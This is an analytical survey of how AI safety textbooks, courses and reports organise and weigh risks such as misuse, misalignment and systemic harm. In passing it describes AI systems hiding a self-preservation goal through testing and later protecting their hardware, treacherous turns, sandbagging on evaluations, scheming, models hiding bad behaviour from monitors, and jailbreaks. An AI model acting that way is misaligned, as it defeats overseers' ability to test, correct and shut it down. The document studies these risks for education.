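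He warns that ignoring present harms makes them seem normal and lets society drift into danger, yet his introduction leaves out privacy breaches, environmental damage and several other present harms because other writers have covered them well. It also lists misinformation among the omitted harms, though Chapter 1 has a section on AI-generated disinformation. He wanted the space for new, large-scale and sometimes irreversible threats that society isn't ready for, and he wasn't calling the omitted harms unimportant.

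Four subjects show how much depends on the choice of discipline:

- **Deception** comes last in the overview of rogue AI and then returns in Section 3.4, where it has about six pages, followed by about ten on power. It therefore comes late in both places, but it is hard material that depends on what comes before it.
- **Fairness** has 11 pages in Chapter 6, between law and economics, so Hendrycks treats it mostly as something for AI to aim at. A related case turns up in Chapter 3 as an example of proxy gaming. An American healthcare algorithm used past spending to estimate how ill people were. Hospitals had spent less on black patients, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were.
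- **Wellbeing** has six pages in Chapter 6 on three theories, which equate it with pleasure, with a list of good things or with getting what one wants. Preferences and happiness then have sections of their own. None of these is a risk, but an AI system that pursued a poor theory of wellbeing could do harm while obeying its instructions.
- **Compute governance**, which means controlling the chips and data centres that AI needs, takes up six pages at the end of Chapter 8. Hendrycks argues that computing power is a good target for regulation because AI can't do without it, and because officials can count it and keep people from having it. Its place at the end of the book therefore says nothing about how useful he thinks it is.

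### Endorsements and an earlier criticism

The printed verdicts on the book are endorsements from its own front pages, where publishers put favourable ones. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, praised its account of both the technical challenges and the coordination problems. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, was more guarded. He called it the most comprehensive case that AI poses catastrophic risks and recommended it "even if you disagree with some of Hendrycks' arguments", without saying which ones.

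An engineer who reviewed the 2022 course complained that it lacked concrete threat models. The textbook partly addresses this by opening with stories of how catastrophes could happen, but these come from the 2023 paper, so they may not be a response to the review.

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* includes a story about deception, which the engineer had found hard to connect with disaster. A company tests a new AI system and retrains it until it passes. The system has learned to behave as the tests require while keeping a goal of self-preservation. After its release, it behaves well because it would otherwise be shut down, and people come to depend on it. Once switching it off would be very expensive, it protects some of its hardware and starts to pursue its own goals. The story is more concrete than a general warning, but it skips over the point where people would have their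 best chance to stop the system. The engineer might still have asked how it protects its hardware without anyone noticing in time.

### The online course

The Center for AI Safety also teaches the book as a free online course. The first run was scheduled for 8 July to 4 October 2024, with nine weeks of small-group discussion followed by four weeks for a personal project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*, participants needed about five hours a week. The first session was for introductions, leaving eight for the book's contents.

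The course swapped the order of the book's first two chapters, so participants learned how AI works in week 1 and read about the catastrophes in week 2. The centre planned an advanced track that would skip both weeks if enough people wanted it. Applicants had already chosen to spend 13 weeks on AI safety, so they may have needed less persuasion than someone who had just picked up the book. The new order didn't mean that the centre had become less worried about the catastrophes.

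If each chapter had one session, the 84 pages on collective action in Chapter 7 would get as much discussion as the 41 on complex systems. Participants had two to three hours a week for reading and other material, so they would have had to read 28 to 42 pages an hour to finish Chapter 7. The centre may have assigned only parts of it.

The Center for AI Safety set the course apart from others by its breadth, promising to cover malicious use, accidents and "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI, as well as misalignment and loss of control. It also stressed links with established fields like risk management. Misuse came up in week 2, much earlier than in AGI Safety Fundamentals, but someone who left halfway through would probably still have missed most of the material on governance.

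Later groups also spent their last four weeks on projects. Center for AI Safety's *Featured Projects* lists work from the spring and summer of 2025. The subjects were nearly as varied as the book's, including adversarial attacks, the future of computing power in China, protection for insiders and the option of not building AGI at all. Smith (2025), who was the centre's programme manager, says in *AI Safety & Society Textbook* that the centre had taught more than 500 students with the book by June 2025.

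The next run, again 13 weeks long, was from 3 November 2025 to 1 February 2026. *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals* (Edson, 2025) advertised it to political scientists and emphasised AI's effects on the balance of power and on peace. That is a natural way to present the book to international relations experts, but it puts the AI race first and doesn't mention rogue AI.

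Other teachers use the book for different purposes. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Canada, lists it as suggested reading. The course includes weeks on formal proofs of safety and the mathematics of goal-directed behaviour. The book keeps formulas to a minimum, so these students presumably don't need it for the technical content, but they may find its chapters on organisations and governments useful.

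A much shorter version is free on the teaching platform Coursera. The home page of *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* calls it "abridged and updated" and lists three modules: what AI can do and why it is improving, the major risks, and governance. As in the longer course, capabilities come before risks. No module is devoted to safety engineering, complex systems, ethics or game theory, which together take up 266 of the textbook's 488 pages.

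## 2023 to 2026: the AI Safety Atlas

Most of Hendrycks's textbook covers ethics, game theory, engineering and other disciplines, while the AI Safety Atlas mostly covers particular problems with AI systems and their proposed solutions. In a 2025 pitch to funders, Grey and colleagues described the two books as complementary. They noted that Hendrycks fits evaluations, monitoring and interpretability into one section, whereas the Atlas has whole chapters on evaluations and interpretability.

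The Atlas grew out of the ten-chapter textbook that Segerie, Grey and Salle had planned for students in France. As of September 2025 it had nine chapters, and Grey and colleagues attached a question to each one. In short form, the questions are:

| Chapter | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Capabilities | Why might AI keep getting more capable and more general? |
| 2. Risks | What can go wrong if it does? |
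| 3. Strategies | What can people do to reduce the risks? |
| 4. Governance | How can people guide the development and use of AI? |
| 5. Evaluations | How can anyone measure whether a system is safe? |
| 6. Specification | Why is it hard to tell AI systems what we want? |
| 7. Generalization | Why might AI systems pursue unintended goals? |
| 8. Scalable oversight | How can people keep control of systems smarter than they are? |
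| 9. Interpretability | What is happening inside an AI system? |

The chapters on risks and generalization had not changed by January 2026. The Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, still listed Grey and colleagues' site as active in July 2026, but the listing doesn't show whether they had revised the text.

### Starting with capabilities

The first chapter covers the trends that make further progress likely, mainly more data, more computing power and larger models. Grey and colleagues place AI systems on continuous scales of capability, generality and autonomy instead of drawing a line between "narrow" and "general" AI. They also define the terms used in the rest of the book and discuss how suddenly AI might advance.

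Grey and Segerie (2024), in *Risks*, then argue that growing capabilities are a problem because the scale of the potential harm grows too. They illustrate this with a diagram of performance and generality, in which risk rises with both. Depending on how AI develops, there might be a long period of catastrophic risk, meaning harm to a large part of humanity, or existential risks might emerge suddenly. They say that the curves are illustrations, not forecasts.

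The claim is convincing about the worst harm a system could do. A model that knows no biology can't help anyone make a virus, and a system that can't plan can't escape its operators. The claim is less convincing about the harm systems actually do. The hospital's booking agent harmed a heart patient with very little ability, and a more capable agent might have understood that the managers didn't want anyone to wait eleven weeks. The Uber crash didn't depend on advanced abilities either.

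Starting with capabilities directs readers towards what future systems could do. It doesn't emphasise either misuse or misalignment over the other, because a more capable model is both more useful to a criminal and more dangerous if it has the wrong goal.

### Matching risks with strategies

In *Risk Decomposition*, a section of the risks chapter, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) sorts risks by who is responsible. A person is responsible for misuse, the AI system itself for misalignment, and no single party for systemic risks.

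The strategies chapter uses the same three classes. Its closing section, CeSIA's *Conclusion*, gives examples of measures against misuse and misalignment, and the Atlas's overview adds examples for systemic risks. The examples of risks below come from *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the 2025 version of the risks chapter.

| Class | Examples of risks | Examples of strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons | Monitored access to models, defensive technologies, laws and social norms |
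| Misalignment | Specification gaming (reward hacking), treacherous turns, self-improvement | Safer designs, AI systems that help with alignment research, control measures |
| Systemic | Mass unemployment, concentration of power, enfeeblement | Governance, safety culture |

In a treacherous turn, a system behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to succeed. Monitored access means customers use a model on its developer's computers, so the developer can watch for abuse and cut people off.

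The matching works because each class of strategy acts on the party responsible for that class of risk. In the hospital, the managers could stop the corrupt clerk by checking who was editing the waiting list, and they could give the booking agent a better goal. Neither measure would affect the supplier that had switched off its alarm to match a rival, but a rule requiring every supplier to have an alarm would.

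One strategy can serve several classes. For example, a developer who monitors a model for criminal users may also notice the model misbehaving on its own. *The AI Risk Spectrum* has a separate section for factors that make other risks worse, including race dynamics, accidents, indifference and unpredictability, but the three classes of strategy have no separate place for them. Safety culture is a sensible response to accidents and indifference, but readers have to make that connection themselves.

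The core reading in the *Strategies* chapter (Segerie, 2024) takes an estimated 62 minutes, about half the 122 minutes for the risks chapter. Segerie calls *Strategies* "far from exhaustive" and refers readers to a longer list of research agendas.

### No chapter on misuse

The matching ends with the two overview chapters. Grey and colleagues explain that the social and systemic strategies lead into the chapters on governance and evaluations, and that technical problems have chapters of their own. All four of these technical chapters are mainly about misalignment:

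- **Specification** distinguishes reward hacking from reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the mechanism that delivers its reward. It then compares systems that imitate people with systems that learn from feedback.
- **Generalization** is about goal misgeneralization. It also considers whether training could produce a system that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own, and that might hide the goal.
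- **Scalable oversight** includes "sandwiching" experiments, which test whether people who aren't experts can get good work out of a model that knows more than they do. Experts then check the results.
- **Interpretability** covers ways of observing a model's internal parts and ways of changing them to see what happens to its behaviour.

The site's reading times give a rough idea of how much space these subjects get. *Governance* (Martinet, 2024) is listed at 119 minutes, nearly as long as the chapter on risks. *Scalable Oversight* (Grey and Segerie, 2024) is listed at 85 minutes, *Specification* (Grey and Segerie, 2023) at 59, and *Generalization* (Grey, 2023) at 35.

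| Chapter | Core reading (minutes) | Last update |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 122 | November 2024 |
| Strategies | 62 | May 2024 |
| Governance | 119 | December 2024 |
| Specification | 59 | December 2023 |
| Generalization | 35 | December 2023 |
| Scalable oversight | 85 | July 2024 |

Specification, generalization and scalable oversight total 179 minutes, one and a half times as long as governance, even without counting interpretability. Misalignment is clearly the primary risk in the Atlas as a whole, if "primary" means the risk given the most space.

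The result is different for the risks chapter alone. Its 2025 version puts misuse first among the three classes and gives it the most pages, counting each section up to the page where the next one starts.

| Section of *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Pages |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12 |
| Misuse | 20 |
| Misalignment | 14 |
| Systemic risks | 14 |

But these counts depend on where the writers put a few topics. In their 2024 introduction to the chapter, Grey and Segerie discussed biological weapons and cyberattacks as dangerous capabilities. In 2025 the two topics became the first sections of misuse, with three pages each. Without those six pages, misuse would have 14 pages, the same as each of the other classes. The remaining dangerous capabilities, which matter mostly for misalignment, are deception, situational awareness (a system's knowledge of what it is and where it is running),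 power-seeking, autonomous replication and agency. If they counted as misalignment, that class would have 26 pages, more than misuse.

The later chapters do cover some misuse. In an undated revision of the governance chapter that cites sources from 2025, Martinet, Grey and Cizem discuss users who get past a model's safeguards and thieves who copy the model. They leave out military AI because it raises different issues, so the governance chapter has no counterpart to the six pages on autonomous weapons in the risks chapter.

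Grey and colleagues don't say why misuse has no chapter. One likely reason is that the book grew out of an alignment course that covered misuse late. Misuse may also need less explanation than goal misgeneralization, and writers of an open textbook have good reason not to give details about biological weapons.

### Segerie's warnings about single scenarios

Segerie's own chapter contains the clearest warnings against treating these proportions as a ranking. In *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, its Alignment Forum version, he writes that "no scenario captures most of the probability mass". He thinks it is extremely difficult to describe a single risk in a way that holds up to criticism, and notes that the scenarios are often vague. He also treats alignment as one of several classes of strategy.

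The remark about probability applies to scenarios, and a class can contain many scenarios. Suppose a forecaster divides the probability of an AI catastrophe among six of them:

| Scenario | Class | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A | Misalignment | 25% |
| B | Misalignment | 20% |
| C | Misalignment | 15% |
| D | Misuse | 15% |
| E | Misuse | 10% |
| F | Systemic | 15% |

No single scenario has more than a quarter of the probability, but the misalignment scenarios together have 60 per cent. Someone could therefore agree with Segerie about scenarios and still think misalignment is the main danger. His remark does rule out treating any one scenario, such as a treacherous turn, as the main way things could go wrong.

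Segerie also warns that some appealing arguments may be flawed, and his examples bear on misalignment in particular. Alex Turner, the main author of a paper with a theorem on instrumental convergence, now considers that theorem a poor way to think about the problem. Segerie adds that other researchers have criticised the "counting argument", which holds that a trained system is likely to have a hidden goal because there are many more such goals than honest ones.

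These doubts make it harder to justify four chapters on misalignment by calling it the best-established risk. They don't show that misaligned systems are safe, since other arguments and experiments might support the same worry. A better justification for the four chapters is that misalignment involves many technical ideas, and the book's core is for students who want to work on them.

### Moving governance and evaluations forward

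The original plan put evaluations ninth and governance tenth, after all the technical problems. The Atlas moves governance to fourth and evaluations to fifth, and drops agent foundations.

Grey and colleagues give reasons for most of the new chapter order. The governance chapter follows the one on strategies because it develops the systemic measures from that chapter. They treat evaluations as the start of the technical chapters and put them next to governance because a test result can trigger a response from a government or company. Once readers know how to find out what a system does, they can ask how to specify what it should do. The limits of human feedback then lead to the chapters on generalization and scalable oversight. Interpretability comes last, as a tool that could help with many of the earlier problems.

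Some of these links are stronger than others. Readers need to learn about feedback before scalable oversight, as they did in AGI Safety Fundamentals, but they could easily learn about specification without having read about evaluations. The order also has a drawback. The evaluations chapter covers tests for scheming, in which a system hides its goals from its developers, but the full explanation of why a system might scheme comes two chapters later. Until then, students have to rely on the short account in the risks chapter.

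The new order suggests that rules and tests are useful even while alignment remains unsolved. A government can require a dangerous model to pass a test before release without knowing how to fix the model. In the earlier order, governance could look like an afterthought to the technical work.

There were probably practical reasons for the chapter order too. In the earlier Manifund pitch, the writers said the introductory and governance chapters were for general readers and the rest mainly for technical students. A policymaker can now read the first four chapters and stop. Grey had also seen about half the participants in alignment courses leave by the fourth week. Students who leave halfway through a course based on the Atlas will at least have reached governance, but not interpretability.

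The AI Safety Atlas says that no single layer of governance may be enough, and it says much the same about strategies in general. It therefore doesn't necessarily present governance as more reliable than technical work.

The governance chapter has also been changing. In the September 2025 overview, the chapter's main targets for regulation are computing power and data. In their revision, Martinet, Grey and Cizem judge a possible target by whether regulators can measure it, whether they can control it, and whether controlling it would affect what AI systems can do. Computing power passes all three tests, for much the same reasons that Hendrycks gives. Martinet and colleagues also point out that regulators would have to deal with only a few companies, since Nvidia designs about 80 per cent of the chips for AI training. The revision moves data governance to an appendix, presumably because data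 leave less of a physical trace.

### Inside the evaluations chapter

Grey and Segerie also released the evaluations chapter as a paper of about 75 pages. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, divide evaluations by what they measure:

| Property | What the evaluator wants to know | Pages on specific tests |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the system do when pushed to its limit? | 15 |
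| Propensity | What does it tend to do by default? | 7 |
| Control | Do the safeguards hold if the system tries to get around them? | 6 |

A hospital might worry that its AI booking agent could falsify referral dates. For a capability test, its engineers would give a copy of the agent every tool it might need and tell it to change a date. For a propensity test, they would give the agent its ordinary work and see whether it changed any dates without being told to. For a control test, they would assume that the agent would try to cheat, and check whether the hospital's safeguards would still prevent harm.

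An agent can fail any of these tests and pass the others. It may be able to falsify dates but never do so, or it may try but be stopped by a locked database. Deception therefore appears twice in the paper, once as a capability and once as a propensity.

The tests again focus more on misalignment than on misuse. Of the 28 pages on specific tests, only the five on cybercrime are mainly about misuse. The rest cover subjects like autonomous replication, situational awareness and power-seeking. According to the Atlas's overview, the chapter also covers tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the 2025 paper has no section on them.

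Capabilities get about twice as many pages as propensities, which may reflect the state of research more than how dangerous each is. Evaluators can often score an ability by whether the system completes a task, but it is harder to show how a system would behave if it didn't know anyone was testing it. Grey and Segerie warn that two abilities can be more dangerous together than apart. A system that can recognise a test and can also deceive people might hide its abilities during the test and use them later.

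A capability test can prove that a system has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Suppose the booking agent falsifies a date in 1 per cent of its attempts. The chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the engineers could easily conclude that it can't falsify dates. This calculation assumes that the agent is trying, but researchers have shown that they can make language models "sandbag", or do badly on purpose, on tests of dangerous abilities while scoring normally on others.

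To limit these problems, Grey and Segerie recommend varying the tools and information a system has during a test, and combining tests of behaviour with methods that look inside the model. They also warn about "safetywashing", in which a company presents an improvement in ability as an improvement in safety.

The paper spends six pages on frameworks that connect test results to decisions. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out risk levels modelled on those for biology laboratories. Grey and Segerie describe these frameworks as gates that a model must pass before its developer continues. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor (February 2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Voluntary rules therefore weaken the link between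 evaluations and governance, which was Grey and Segerie's reason for putting the two chapters together.

### Readers and funders

In their 2025 pitch, Grey and colleagues reported that more than 400 students had used the Atlas within six months, and gave rough figures for the main programmes:

| Programme | Students |
|---|---|
| Machine Learning for Good bootcamps | 250 a year |
| ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay | About 100 a year |
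| AI Safety Collab | About 80 |
| University of British Columbia, Vancouver | 30 to 50 |

Segerie had taught at both the bootcamps and ENS, so about three quarters of these students were in programmes closely linked to the writers. The other two programmes are better evidence that teachers chose the book on its merits, and both decided to use it again. Grey and colleagues quote the Vancouver organiser, who called it the best and most up-to-date introduction they knew of.

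Readers gave the newer chapters an average of 4.2 out of 5 and the older ones 3.7. Students particularly wanted more connections between ideas, which the early chapters lacked. The writers had started using AI tools to go through hundreds of sources for the evaluations chapter and parts of the risks chapter. They hoped this would help them keep up with new research, and they thought it had already improved students' feedback.

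The Atlas's AI-generated audio versions were less successful, and the site lists known errors in several of them. For example, the audio for *Specification* presents a thought experiment about a cleaning robot as a real experiment. A note on *Generalization* includes the complaint "a lot of slop at the end".

Alejandro Acelas, who planned to use material from the risks chapter at a bootcamp, commented on a talk about it. He thought it explained the different kinds of risk very clearly, but he didn't want it to be participants' only view of the future of AI. He also thought the talk overstated evidence from two studies that AI already makes biological attacks easier. In one study, the language models' plans contained serious mistakes, and in the other, a leading expert had advised the students who succeeded. These criticisms matter most to readers who consider misuse the most immediate risk.

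The money for the first six months came from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, and from Ryan Kidd, who made a grant through the funding platform Manifund. By 2025 the project had one full-time worker, and the pitch set out what more money would add:

| Funding | Chapters |
|---|---|
| €47,000 for 6 months | Improve four: strategies, specification, generalization and interpretability |
| €94,000 for 12 months | Improve all nine and add cooperative AI |
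| €134,000 for 12 months | Also add cybersecurity for AI |
| €183,000 for 12 months | Also add agent foundations |

Some gaps in the outline reflect a shortage of money and time. The original plan included agent foundations, and the writers still wanted to cover it if they could afford to. But they didn't propose a chapter on misuse at any level of funding. The closest was the chapter on cybersecurity.

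### The mapping for the Global Partnership on AI

The Atlas also influenced a project for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. Hodes and Corruble wrote the project's report, *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (2025), with support from Segerie. Corruble also advises the Atlas. Neither the partnership's members nor those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) approved the report, so it doesn't represent the views of either body.

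According to the OECD, the mapping builds on the Atlas and on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large database of AI risks. It pairs risks with solutions, as the Atlas does, but its categories are different:

| Category in the mapping | Nearest place in the Atlas |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | None of the three classes |
| Malicious use | Misuse |
| Loss of control | Misalignment |
| Race dynamics | A factor that makes all three classes worse |

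For malicious use, the mapping lists tests in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. For loss of control, it lists ways to detect unusual behaviour and contain the system. The solutions for discrimination and toxicity include audits and monitoring of systems in use.

Discrimination fits poorly with the Atlas's argument that danger grows with capability, since a simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate. Governments also already have laws against discrimination, so officials would expect a guide to existing solutions to cover it.

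## 2023 to 2026: Surveys, official reports and university courses with other outlines

Hodes and Corruble kept the Atlas's pairing of risks with solutions but changed its categories. Other writers drew up their own outlines for researchers, engineers, officials and students. Most of these outlines are organized by the work people do to make AI safe. When they list risks, their headings sometimes resemble those in the textbooks but don't cover exactly the same risks.

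### Training first, then checking

*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (Ji et al., 2023) divides alignment work into two parts. Forward alignment means training a system to have the right aims. Backward alignment means checking whether the training worked (assurance) and governing the people who build and use the system. The two parts form a cycle because what people learn from checking one system can change how they train the next.

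In the hospital example, forward alignment would include teaching the booking agent that some patients can't wait. Backward alignment would include testing the agent on last year's waiting list and setting a rule that suppliers must leave their alarms on. This survey therefore treats governance as part of alignment, whereas Hendrycks's textbook and the Atlas cover it in a separate chapter.

Training comes first because people can't check a system before it exists. Neither half is about a particular risk, so their order isn't a ranking of risks. Readers would have to go to the text to find out which danger the survey presents as the main one.

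### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind intends to prevent AGI from causing severe harm, meaning harm on a scale that affects humanity as a whole. They divide the risks into four areas:

| Area | What happens | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the system to do harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
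| Misalignment | The system knowingly does harm that the developer didn't intend | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The system does harm without realising it | The real world is complex |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from many people, organisations or systems interacting, with no single one at fault | Incentives and culture |

Shah and colleagues wanted each area to contain risks that people can reduce in similar ways, so they have no heading such as "cyberattacks". To stop a criminal from using a model to attack a power station, the developer has to keep the criminal away from the model's dangerous abilities. If a misaligned model could attack the power station unprompted, the developer has to restrain the model itself.

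They also say the division is "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and don't cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They would usually respond to such a case with defences from both areas.

The word "knowingly" makes some cases hard to place. The heart patient's death is a case of misalignment if the booking agent knew it was harming the patient against its developer's wishes, and a mistake if it didn't. Shah and colleagues use "know" broadly enough to cover even an instinctive bias that a model picked up in training. Still, identical deaths at two hospitals could belong in different areas, and investigators might have to look inside the models to tell which was which.

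The supplier's missing alarm is even harder to classify. Shah and colleagues call a harm structural only if nobody could have prevented it by changing only one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. Turning one alarm back on would have saved the patient, so the death isn't structural by this test, even though competition explains why the alarm was off. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay had proposed a structural perspective for cases like this one, so Shah and colleagues use the word "structural" more narrowly.

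The definition of misuse also leaves out a government that builds its own system to spy on its critics, because it requires a user to act against the developer's intent. Hendrycks counts such spying as malicious use. The narrower definition makes sense in a paper about what a developer should do, since a developer is unlikely to plan defences against itself.

Shah and colleagues list misuse first but don't rank it against misalignment. They rank only mistakes, which they think are significantly less likely than either to cause severe harm. They reason that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well for mistakes by AI.

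For these reasons, the paper leaves mistakes out of the rest of its discussion. It also leaves out structural risks, but for almost the opposite reason. It describes them as a much bigger category, in which each risk may need its own solution and many need new norms or institutions that an AI developer would struggle to create. A contents list that covered only misuse and misalignment would not show that the paper leaves out the other two categories for different reasons.

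### Defences that appear twice

The two remaining areas have separate plans. For misuse, the developer first tests whether a model has a dangerous ability. If so, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, watches for suspicious use, limits access to approved users and protects the weights from theft. A red team then attacks the system to look for ways past these measures. The team gets advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker might put in much more effort.

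The first line of defence against misalignment is better training, with AI systems helping people to supervise tasks they couldn't judge alone. The second is to treat the model like an employee who might be disloyal, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does, in case the training has failed. Shah and colleagues warn that developers may not want to use the monitor's verdicts for further training, since the model could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

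Monitoring and access limits therefore appear in both plans. They are aimed at the user in one and at the model in the other, but a company could build much of the equipment once and use it for both. Because of this overlap, grouping risks by shared defences separates misuse from misalignment less cleanly than the table suggests.

The choice of defences also depends on assumptions about timing. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, so they favour methods that companies can quickly apply to current systems. They put off work on risks that might be specific to superintelligence, which they can do because they assume that abilities won't leap far ahead without a large increase in inputs such as computing power. Without such a leap, developers would have a chance to find flaws in the plan as they go. If the assumption is wrong, the postponed risks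 could matter much sooner.

### Three questions for policymakers

Bengio and colleagues divide their official report into three chapters on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage those risks. The chapters have 28, 52 and 50 pages, counting from the first page of each chapter to the first page of the next. The Atlas opens with a similar sequence of capabilities, risks and strategies.

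The background chapter is largely about the future, with 12 pages on capabilities by 2030 and six on current capabilities. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added more specific scenarios and forecasts, drawing on new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. They think progress could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically.

This emphasis fits the problem they want to help policymakers with, which they call the "evidence dilemma". A government may get stuck with measures that don't work if it acts too early, or leave people unprotected if it waits for conclusive evidence. A forecast helps it judge how long it can safely wait. Shah and colleagues use the same phrase but conclude that severe harms call for precaution before the evidence is clear. The official report describes the risks of acting early and of waiting, and leaves the decision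 to governments.

The third chapter doesn't follow the division of risks in the second. Its sections cover technical and institutional challenges, risk management practices, technical safeguards, open-weight models (which anyone can download and change) and society's resilience. An official who has just read about AI-assisted fraud therefore can't turn to a matching section on what to do about it. The arrangement lets Bengio and colleagues explain a measure once, even if it reduces several risks. But readers can't divide the chapter's 50 pages among malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks to see which gets the most attention.

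Under DeepMind's plan for misuse, a developer whose model lacks a dangerous ability needs no further defences against its misuse. Some of the evidence in the report makes it harder for a company to argue that its model is safe because it lacks such an ability. Bengio and colleagues write that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. They also warn that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

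### From risk assessment to resilience

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out in July 2026, after a May meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries. It is presented as a companion to the official report, whose chair, Yoshua Bengio, also sat on the Singapore document's steering committee. The two have different outlines because the Singapore document is a research agenda.

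Its main report follows a system from assessment to use. Risk assessment comes first because developers use the results to decide how to build a system and whether to release it. Development covers specifying, building and verifying the system, and control covers monitoring the running system and intervening in it. Societal resilience covers preparing for the failures and attacks that these measures don't prevent. In the hospital, that would include a shared register of AI incidents, so that other hospitals could learn from one patient's death.

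The first edition, from 2025, had only the first three parts. The 2026 edition made resilience a fourth part because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. It describes resilience as "elevated", which suggests that some of the material was already in the 2025 edition under other headings.

Open-weight models illustrate why they made the change. The writers estimate that these models are three to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or take it back. Protection then has to come from others, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA or programmers who quickly fix the software flaws that attackers look for.

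A note for policymakers sorts the same research again, this time into seven policy areas:

1. Cyber misuse
2. Biological and chemical security
3. Child safety and image-based abuse
4. Mental health and consumer protection
5. AI agents in the economy
6. Open-weight models
7. Loss of control and the oversight of automated AI development

For each area, the note refers readers to the relevant sections of the main report. Counting these references shows how the two outlines correspond.

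| Part of the main report | Pages | Policy areas that refer to it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 10 | 6 of 7 |
| Development | 14 | 6 of 7 |
| Control | 4 | 2 of 7 |
| Societal resilience | 6 | 7 of 7 |

Resilience is the last part and a short one, but it is the only part that every policy area draws on, which supports giving it its own heading. The number of references doesn't measure how much work each part needs, though, because a single reference can stand for a small project or a huge one.

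Control has the fewest pages, at four, but the writers call AI behaviour that undermines control a "major challenge" for safety testing. Some of the research on it appears elsewhere, such as the section in the first part on assessing loss-of-control risk. A reader who judged the writers' concern about loss of control by the page count, or by Control's last place in the policy note, would probably underestimate it.

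The 2026 edition also has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. Its ten principles include giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. The principles run from design through testing to operation, so this outline also follows the life of a system. At 30 pages without references, the companion report is nearly as long as the 34 pages of the main report's four parts combined.

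### The opening weeks of four university courses

Stanford's *CS120* (2025) was a broad course on the technical problems of making AI safe. Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025) was an advanced seminar in which students debated research papers. Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) was a graduate course taught by Boaz Barak, who works part-time at OpenAI. Stanford's *CS 152 Trust and Safety* (2026) is about how people abuse online services and AI systems, and only two of its scheduled lectures have AI safety in the title.

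| Course | Term | Early topics | Late topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, CS120 | Autumn 2025 | What "safe AI" means, rewards and human preferences | Evaluation and governance, scalable oversight |
| Princeton, COS 598A | Spring 2025 | Attackers and misuse, then alignment | Power, liability, regulation and economic effects |
| Harvard, CS 2881R | Autumn 2025 | How companies train language models, then attackers and security | Persuasion, military uses and surveillance, possible futures |
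| Stanford, CS 152 | Spring 2026 | Trust and safety, then AI safety and misuse in the third class | Scams, misinformation, content moderation |

Stanford's CS120 starts with how developers tell a system what people want, then covers attackers in week 5 and interpretability in week 6. Week 7 includes an optional lecture called "Electric Sheep: What Is Intelligence and Does It Want?" By then, students have spent weeks on preferences, data and AI's effects on mental health, none of which requires a view about whether AI systems have wants. AGI Safety Fundamentals had covered similar questions about intelligence and goals in its first two weeks, because its whole argument depended on them.

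Princeton groups its classes into specification and robustness, assurance, and governance. This is close to the order in the survey by Ji and colleagues, although the schedule doesn't cite it as a source. Within the first group, misuse comes before alignment. The suggested papers for the misuse class are mostly about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Jailbreaks are a practical topic for a first debate because students who know some machine learning can try them.

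The length of Princeton's reading lists is a poor guide to risk. The class on adversarial robustness and misuse has nine suggested papers and the class on interpretability has 32, but students choose from these lists, and each class has only two debates, on one or two papers each. The longer list probably reflects how much researchers have published on interpretability.

Guest speakers may also affect the order of topics. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", lectured in the third class at Harvard, the ninth at Princeton and the seventh week of Stanford's CS120. He spoke about attacks on models at both Harvard and Stanford, so the topic came near the start of Harvard's course and in the second half of Stanford's.

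### Why Harvard's order is partly an accident

Before the Harvard course, Barak's *Call for suggestions* listed the ways AI could go wrong that he hoped to cover: malfunction, misuse, societal upheaval, an arms race, surveillance, bias, misalignment and loss of control, in that order. The course schedule doesn't follow this list. The eighth of its 13 lectures included scheming and deception, and the twelfth covered surveillance and military uses.

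In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, his introduction for prospective students, Barak said he wanted to focus on measurement and scale. He expected that researchers could usually improve a safety property once they could measure it. He also wanted students to ask whether each problem and solution gets better or worse as AI systems grow. Both themes apply to attackers as much as to scheming, so they don't favour a particular risk.

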